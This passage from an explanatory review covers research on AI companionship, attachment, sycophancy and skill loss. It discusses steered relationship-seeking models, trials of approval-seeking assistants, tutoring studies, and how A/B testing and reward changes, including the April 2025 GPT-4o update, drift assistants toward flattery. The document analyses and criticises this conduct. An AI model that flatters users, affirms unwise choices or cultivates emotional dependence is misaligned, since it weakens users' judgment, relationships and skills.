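Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that outside researchers can download and alter. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers (its activations) that represents the text so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and adding it to the activations pushes the model's replies in a chosen direction:

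h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. Relationship-seeking replies contained humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of personal investment in the user. The model was warmest at λ = 1, formal and distant at λ = −1, and behaved as Meta had released it at λ = 0. Below, "friendly" refers to versions with λ above 0 and "reserved" to versions with λ below 0.

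Instructing the model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can persuade a model to drop its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the scores of models that relied on instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25. When 297 people judged the steered replies, perceived friendliness rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent.

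The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), whether to discuss personal matters or debate British policy, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between them, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

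### What changed over four weeks

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the reserved ones. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Average lead of friendly over reserved versions | Change over the four weeks |
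|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) | Lead stayed steady |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for friendly ones |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for friendly ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The researchers used the sadness rating, which they call separation distress, as their main measure of wanting. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The figures therefore fit either a slow growth in attachment or an attachment that people noticed only when their access was about to end.

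Because people may misreport their feelings, the trial also included a test of behaviour. At the end, the researchers said they would shut the servers down, and let each person either finish at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers did not randomise this comparison. On average, people did not say goodbye to friendly versions more often than to reserved ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

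Kirk and colleagues then estimated separately whether each person's liking (ratings of engagingness and likeability) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% whose liking fell while wanting rose showed a pattern that the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. But that 23.0% includes people whose enjoyment fell only slightly and whose sadness rose only slightly, as well as people who became strongly dependent, and random variation in the ratings alone would put some people in it. Comparing groups is more informative, because the same noise affects both. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a reserved one, one more person showed the pattern, which implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. For every 11 people who discussed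 personal matters with a friendly version instead of debating policy with a reserved one, one more person showed it, which implies a rise from about 18% to 27%.

This attachment brought no lasting improvement in how people felt. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and the friendly and reserved groups did not differ detectably. On emotional health, the trial was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is tiny. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this effect also shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the debaters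 had improved a little, so personal conversations may have lacked a benefit rather than caused direct harm.

Memory mattered less than the recollections from April 2025 suggest. Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how engaging they found it or on their psychological health, though it made them see the model as slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. The memories were summaries of short conversations, so the result may not apply to an assistant that can draw on years of a user's chats.

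### Why a one-session test picks the wrong version

Most pre-release tests resemble the first day of this trial. A developer choosing between a friendly and a reserved version after one conversation would release the friendly one, which leads by 11 points on engagingness and is no less helpful. Four weeks later, most of that lead would be gone, and its users would be sadder to lose it than users of the reserved version would be to lose theirs. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but the trial was too short to test this.

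A longer test would help only if it measured whether people like the assistant or merely want to use it. A company can't tell the difference by counting return visits. The trial doesn't show how often users would return on their own, because the researchers set the schedule and paid people to follow it.

The effect of the dose also makes a rule hard to write. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people found the model off-putting and became less attached to it, a reaction Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease that almost-human robots can cause. A developer could most easily write a rule against extreme behaviour, such as claims of lived experience, but users already dislike that. The dose that produced the most attachment is closer to how popular assistants already talk.

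Kirk and colleagues sent 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points for each year of release. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama steered to λ = 0.28, a little over halfway to the steering strength at which attachment peaked. The researchers suggest that tuning models to the preferences people express in single conversations may explain the trend. The data are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if companies had decided that friendly products sell. The data also stop at 2025 and depend on one model's judgment of single replies.

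A training change could reverse the trend, because people in the trial came to like a reserved assistant more as they used it. But the developer would have to release a version that people like less when they first compare it with another.

### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

Warmth and approval-seeking tend to go together. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on tests of approval-seeking rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of agreement by giving every version of their assistant the same instructions about tone and style. One version of GPT-4o affirmed whatever the user thought, a neutral one set out several perspectives, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. A second pass removed any validating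 phrases from the neutral version's replies. A fourth group used no assistant.

The trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the American census. Those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical agreement might do damage. Each week participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the assistant and from close friends and family.

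The gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, for people with the approval-seeking version than for people with the neutral one (d = 0.19). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the approval-seeking version would be more inclined towards AI about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference. The gap narrowed early and then stayed much the same, which is evidence of a lasting shift rather than a growing one. People's sense of being understood by the assistant did grow over the three weeks, and it grew faster in the approval-seeking group, although the assistant remembered nothing between conversations.

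People in the approval-seeking group were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard against which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the approval-seeking group the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers also tested whether an agreeable assistant had made people think worse of those they were in conflict with, but a separate study of 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation. Satisfaction was one of many exploratory measures, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

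Smaller studies help explain how an agreeable assistant comes to compete with friends. In a survey of 228 people, participants said they valued emotional support and recognition far more from someone close to them than from an AI system. But when 391 other people discussed a real problem with either an approval-seeking or a neutral assistant, they rated the approval-seeking one higher on emotional support and recognition, and the two about equally on practical advice. In a third study, 592 people had a single conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the approval-seeking assistant expected that being understood would take more effort (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). That feeling could gradually lead to fewer conversations with friends, although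 the three-week trial found no such drop.

In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The approval-seeking version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those people mostly said it understood them best, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Developers therefore won't solve the problem by letting users choose a personality, because many will choose the agreeable one.

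### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, with different instructions for using it. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, none of the randomly assigned conditions made a significant difference, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month worse off.

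The study randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to use it. The link between heavy use and loneliness could therefore exist because long conversations make people lonely, because loneliness leads people to talk longer, or because something else causes both. If 100 participants lost a job or a partner during the month, talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and ended up lonelier, the data would link heavy use to loneliness even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this problem, because the loss came later.

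The distinction is easy to miss in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), which reports that voice use in the same trial was associated with better emotional wellbeing after controlling for time spent. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them a version. If voice encourages one sort of person to talk longer and text encourages another, comparing people with equal minutes means comparing different sorts of people, and the benefit of random assignment is lost.

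Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence there too. A trial of about a thousand volunteers will include few such extreme users, and its average can hide what happens to them.

The fixed timetable in the trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids the problem of chosen use, but nobody could use the model for longer than the researchers allowed, so nobody could lose control of their use. The trial by Fang and colleagues let people choose how much to use the model, but it cannot show what caused the harm. To allow free use and still identify the cause of harm, researchers would have to assign people at random to different versions of an assistant and then let them use it as much as they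 liked for several months.

### How much the trials can support

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks, and cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. The trials therefore cover little more than the beginning of the relationship. Within a month, ratings of how engaging the chatbot was moved in opposite directions for friendly and reserved versions, so extrapolating any of these trends to a year is risky. The effects might grow, or they might fade as people tire of the assistant and stop using it.

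Some shorter-term evidence is more favorable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each session and was lower than the control group's on most days. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring, and the analysis covered only participants who completed all seven days. This result doesn't contradict the longer trials, since mood can improve after each session without changing over a month. Kirk and colleagues also found that friendly versions improved mood right after a conversation.

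Most of the measures are also self-reports, and someone who has spent three weeks with an agreeable assistant might rate everything a little differently, including their friends. Almost all the effects are small, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they could still add up to something serious across hundreds of millions of users. That is a fair argument for studying the question further, but it doesn't show that many people would be badly affected, because a small average shift could be a slight change in everyone or a large change in a few. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a vulnerable group, but the effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI.

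### Attachment, addiction or ordinary use

Researchers disagree about whether to call emotional dependence on chatbots an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández and others (2025) questioned the idea, arguing that there was too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or can no longer function normally. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, and argues that such use may reinforce unhealthy beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. It is a viewpoint article based on early clinical observations, so its proposal still needs testing.

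The evidence for addiction comes largely from people who say they have a problem. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a University of British Columbia analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards. Users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, and some had tried to quit and failed. The researchers attribute the pull to how easily a chatbot grants almost any request, and UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that they think chatbot design could be partly to blame. Like the forum posts that Zhu and colleagues studied, these posts cannot show how common the problem is.

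Questionnaires, by contrast, can overcount dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A share that high probably includes a good deal of ordinary reliance.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. One study covered by the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, which merges a feeling with a loss of control. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* separates the two. Familiarity and affection can make someone want to return to a conversation. Emotional dependence concerns how much they need it to manage distress and whether they can still control their use. Two people may each spend an hour a day with an assistant,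 one for fun and the other because nothing else calms them down, so counting hours won't distinguish them.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations, excluding role-play, donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours connected with emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or a threat to the person's autonomy, and separately marked any sign of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72), but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5% (12). A company that intervened whenever it saw one of the behaviours would therefore interrupt at least 60 conversations in which no harm was visible, although some of those users may have come to harm that they never mentioned to the chatbot.

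The transcripts also show why a filter that checks one message at a time does badly here. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained one of the 14 behaviours, and the researchers found that a behaviour's significance depended on what accompanied it, such as distress or a lack of other support. Openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, so a filter that can read the whole history could catch some of them.

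On a strict definition of dependence, the randomised trials found some of its components more clearly than dependence itself. People in them missed the assistant, wanted more AI companionship and came to value its advice almost as much as their friends'. The trials did not show that people struggled to stop, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in time spent with others. The forum posts describe both problems but have no comparison group. It seems reasonable to call what the trials measured "attachment", as long as that means missing the assistant a little, but not "addiction".

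### Repairing a model after people are attached

A developer who discovers that an assistant encourages dependence can retrain it to be more reserved or add a rule against some of its behaviour, but either change takes something away from people who are already attached. In February 2023, Vice reported in an article cited by Kirk and colleagues that users of Replika were in crisis after their companions suddenly began to reject them sexually. The app was still there and remembered its users, but its personality had changed.

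The companion app Soulmate closed later that year. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which its users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Zhu and colleagues include a Reddit post from someone who became distressed when a platform changed after a long period of emotional dependence. An automatic classifier found more disgust, fear and anger in the post than sadness. These accounts come from people upset enough to talk about it, so they cannot show how common such grief is. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024. Both heavy voice users and ordinary ones were somewhat sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users were slightly more distressed by them. Few in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

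In the four-week trial, separation distress rose mostly when people were about to lose access, which makes early repair harder to justify to a company. A survey in the third week might have shown no problem, and the company would learn how attached its users were only when the prospect of losing access upset them.

The goodbye test also suggests that how a model says goodbye matters. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for every other version. They had used a cold model all month, so losing a warm one did not cause their reaction. Still, a developer who replaces a warm model with a cold one overnight risks giving the warm model's most attached users a similarly cold goodbye.

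A developer could keep the old version available to those who want it, which spares them the loss but leaves them dependent. It could also make the model less warm gradually. The steering method shows that fine adjustment is possible, at least in a model whose activations the developer can access, but none of these trials reduced the model's warmth for people who had already grown attached. Complaints would be a poor measure of whether a gradual change was working, since the people who had depended most on the old version would probably complain most.

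## Loss of skill from help that is correct every time

People can also come to depend on an assistant without feeling attached to it, because they stop practising what it does for them. A student might ask for the solution to every homework problem and get a correct, clear answer each time. No usage policy forbids the request, so a filter has nothing to block. A rater who checks the answer against a textbook finds no mistake, and the student is happy with it. A rater choosing between the full solution and a hint would probably prefer the solution, because the student asked for it. The harm is the practice she missed, and no response contains any sign of it.

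### Why average results hide the loss

Suppose a tool works 90% of the time, and its user then succeeds on 95% of her tasks. The rest of the time she relies on her own skill, which is enough for 80% of tasks. Her overall success rate is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

If her unaided skill later falls to 40%, the rate becomes:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

Her skill has halved, but her results have dropped by only four points and are still better than the 80% success rate of someone who never had the tool. Even with no skill left, she would succeed on 85.5% of tasks. An employer who looked only at the average would see little wrong until the tool failed, when she would get 60 tasks in 100 wrong instead of 20. The loss would be even harder to notice with a more reliable tool. If the tool worked 99% of the time, the same fall in skill would lower her results by only 0.4 points.

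These averages count every failure equally. If a failure while the tool is down is k times as bad as any other, the expected harm per task is 0.18 + 0.02k for someone who never had the tool and 0.045 + 0.06k for the user whose skill has faded. The user with faded skill is worse off once k exceeds about 3.4. It may well be higher than that for a student who loses access to her homework assistant in the final exam, but it probably isn't for someone who has forgotten how to format a spreadsheet.

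Companies' own records are unlikely to reveal the problem. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), data on AI use make it much easier to see people applying skills they already have than forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure new skills, but not at the scale at which people use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

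### What people learn when a tool supplies the answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students, from about fifty classes, attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session they first practised material they had already covered, using their notes and textbook. The researchers randomly assigned some students to also use GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Others got GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints without revealing the answer.

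During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On a later test without the tools, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI. A school that judged the tools by practice grades would have preferred GPT Base to practice without AI, though GPT Base was the only option that left students worse off. Asking the students would not have helped much, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

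Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, the trial supports a causal claim about these students over a few sessions. But GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, so wrong answers could have caused part of the harm.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ruled out that explanation. They ran three randomised trials in which they gave some American adults access to GPT-5. In the two trials on fractions, the model's instructions contained each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 5 to 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to work on alone. People could skip a problem, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

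| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so the group without AI lost 43 people and the AI group lost 6. In the second trial they instead tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is probably the better estimate for fractions.

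Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra skipping. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people straight away, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

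Working professionals can fail to learn a skill in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete, correct solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

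The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a gap of 17%, or two letter grades. The group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned by fixing those errors. Random assignment supports a causal claim here too, but the study covers one package and one hour. The researchers also told people to work as fast as they could, which encourages copying.

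Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. The four people who handed all the coding to the assistant finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors were the next fastest and averaged 65%. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% for the three patterns that relied most on the assistant and from 65% to 86% for the other three. Each pattern includes only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been more capable programmers.

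### Losing a skill already acquired

In these trials people mostly failed to gain a skill. There is less evidence about whether AI erodes skills that people have had for years. The main studies come from medicine and concern a narrower kind of AI than a chat assistant. They compare the same professionals before and after using AI, with no randomized control group.

A colonoscopy lets a doctor find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma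 in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

This design cannot establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of clinics without AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), raised this extra workload as another possible cause. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences.

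Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than before they had AI. They may have lost skill that the AI did not fully replace. But tiredness or a change in the patients would also lower detection, whether or not the AI was on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and called it an early signal.

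Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

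| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably worse after AI use ended than before it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

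The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. About 17 months separated the less experienced doctors' work before AI from their work after it, so learning on the job could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and others, which found no decline in unaided detection.

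### Whether losing a skill is a harm

People often give up skills without regretting it. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Someone who has forgotten long division and spends the time saved on something better may have gained overall.

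Whether losing a skill matters depends partly on whether a person needs it to judge the assistant's output. A driver who knows nothing about the stars can still usually tell when GPS is wrong, because the street signs don't match the screen. A programmer who can't follow the code an assistant wrote has no such easy check, because the program may run well for months before an error appears. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz around this problem, testing debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out writing code, because they expect its finer details to matter less as AI does more of it. The AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, which is the skill a programmer needs most when the assistant's code is wrong.

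This also changes the worked example, which assumed that the user's success rate stays at 95% when the tool is working. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and she reaches 95% by catching half of its mistakes. If she can no longer catch them, her success rate with the tool drops to 90%, and her overall rate drops to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. That is still better than 80%, but she has lost most of her advantage. Her overall rate started at 93.5%, so she has lost 8.5 points, 4.5 of them on tasks where the tool appeared to work.

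A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a student who doesn't understand fractions can't go on to algebra.

Not everyone may need to be able to check an assistant's work. Patients rarely know enough to verify a diagnosis, and they manage because other people do. By that reasoning, a society needs enough people who can check AI's code, and the rest can safely forget how. Where an assistant makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, her corrections may even make things worse. For some tasks, people can judge the assistant's accuracy without expertise, as when they compare a weather forecast with the weather. But a flaw in a legal contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute, so someone has to be able to read the contract.

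People who check AI's work also have to learn how. Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI now answered basic questions about how to write something, so those questions no longer reached senior colleagues. These are impressions rather than test results, but employers may later expect these developers to supervise AI's work.

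### Learning modes and deliberate friction

Some developers now offer modes meant to protect learning. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but do not say how many people use them.

The best evidence for tutoring modes is GPT Tutor, which largely prevented the harm that GPT Base caused. But students who used it scored no higher on tests than those who practised alone, and the researchers had assigned it to them. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concluded that AI can support learning when the programme forbids it to give answers and has it focus on strategy and reflection. In that study too, the students did not choose the restriction.

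People who can choose how to use an AI often ask it for answers. In the second fractions trial, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The answer-seekers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well before the AI appeared, but they chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. If asking for answers was the cause, an optional learning mode would mostly attract people who prefer hints and would have lost little without it, while most of the answer-seekers would leave it off.

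A user in a hurry can also open a different assistant. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A student with homework due in the morning has a stronger reason to cheat, and nobody is recording her screen. Liu and colleagues therefore expect measures such as Socratic assistants, which reply with questions, to be only "band-aids", though they call for testing whether such an assistant avoids the harm.

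Schools and employers are better placed to make people do some of the work themselves, because they can choose the tool and test people without it. An adult using an assistant at home has nobody to require this of her, and AI companies have commercial reasons not to slow her down. Making hints the default would also frustrate people with good reasons to want the answer, such as a nurse who needs to convert a dose quickly or a student who already understands the method. An assistant often can't tell that student from one who doesn't understand it.

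An assistant can add friction and still give the answer. Two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and both were in one of the high-scoring groups. An assistant could encourage this by supplying the code and then asking what would happen if one line changed. Slowing people down probably won't help by itself, since programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

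Regular work without the tool is another option, but results from the Polish clinics suggest it may not be enough. The AI system there already switched off automatically on some days, so the doctors kept practising without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, those days did not prevent it.

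## Approval-seeking that comes from commercial metrics

A student who asks for a solution and gets a hint may press the thumbs-down button or use a different assistant next time. The company tracks both reactions, so it has a reason to make its assistant give her the solution. It also has a reason to make the assistant flatter her, since people who enjoy praise tend to rate an assistant highly and come back. User approval can shape an assistant by two routes, which need different remedies.

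Training can make a model seek approval when user approval becomes a reward signal, because the model learns to produce more of what users like. Selection can have the same effect even if every reward signal is sound. The company builds several candidate models, system prompts or features, A/B tests them on samples of users, and releases the one with the best commercial metrics. The candidates will differ a little in how agreeable they are, and if users return more often to the agreeable ones, the company will tend to release those.

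Giving approval less weight in training repairs only the training route, because the retrained candidates still go through the same A/B test.

### How small choices add up

Suppose that for each update, a company builds five candidate versions of its AI assistant and releases the one that scores highest on a metric, such as the share of users who return the next day. Suppose also that this metric has a correlation of 0.5 with agreeableness across candidates. We can measure agreeableness in standard deviations from the mean, so a candidate at +1 is more agreeable than about 84% of those the company might have built.

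If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the best of five candidates scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the metric. With a correlation of 0.5, half of that lead carries over to agreeableness:

0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58

If each new set of five candidates varies around the model just released, each release adds 0.58 on average, for a total of about 2.9 after five releases. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering assistant and none of the five decisions looks unusual. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so five releases can happen quickly.

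The 2.9 is an average. Each choice depends a good deal on luck, and a company that followed this procedure would have about a one in twelve chance of ending up with a less agreeable assistant than it started with. If developers retrained the model so that every candidate became one standard deviation less agreeable, the drift over two more releases would, on average, cancel the change.

The size of the drift depends on the assumptions:

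| Assumption changed | Average shift after five releases |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| The company compares two candidates instead of five | 1.4 |
| The correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Each new batch starts halfway back towards the original model | 1.1 |
| The company corrects the metric for agreeableness | 0 |

Training each version against a fixed written standard pulls the model towards its old behaviour, so a batch of candidates might start partway back towards that behaviour. To correct the metric, the team would subtract half of each candidate's measured agreeableness from its score. The corrected score doesn't correlate with agreeableness, and the company gives up only about 13% of the improvement it would otherwise have made on its metric. But the team needs a good test of agreeableness to do this.

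The shifts are measured relative to how much the candidates vary, so if a team's candidates barely differ in agreeableness, users might not notice even a shift of 2.9 units. The correlation of 0.5 is also an assumption, and it could fall to zero once an assistant is as agreeable as people want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves both routes. By spring 2025 OpenAI had prepared several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting approval-seeking.

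Changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. As an invented example, suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering response scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change moves 15% of the total weight to approval, the honest response still scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.645. If a second change moves another 15%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training begins to favour flattery.

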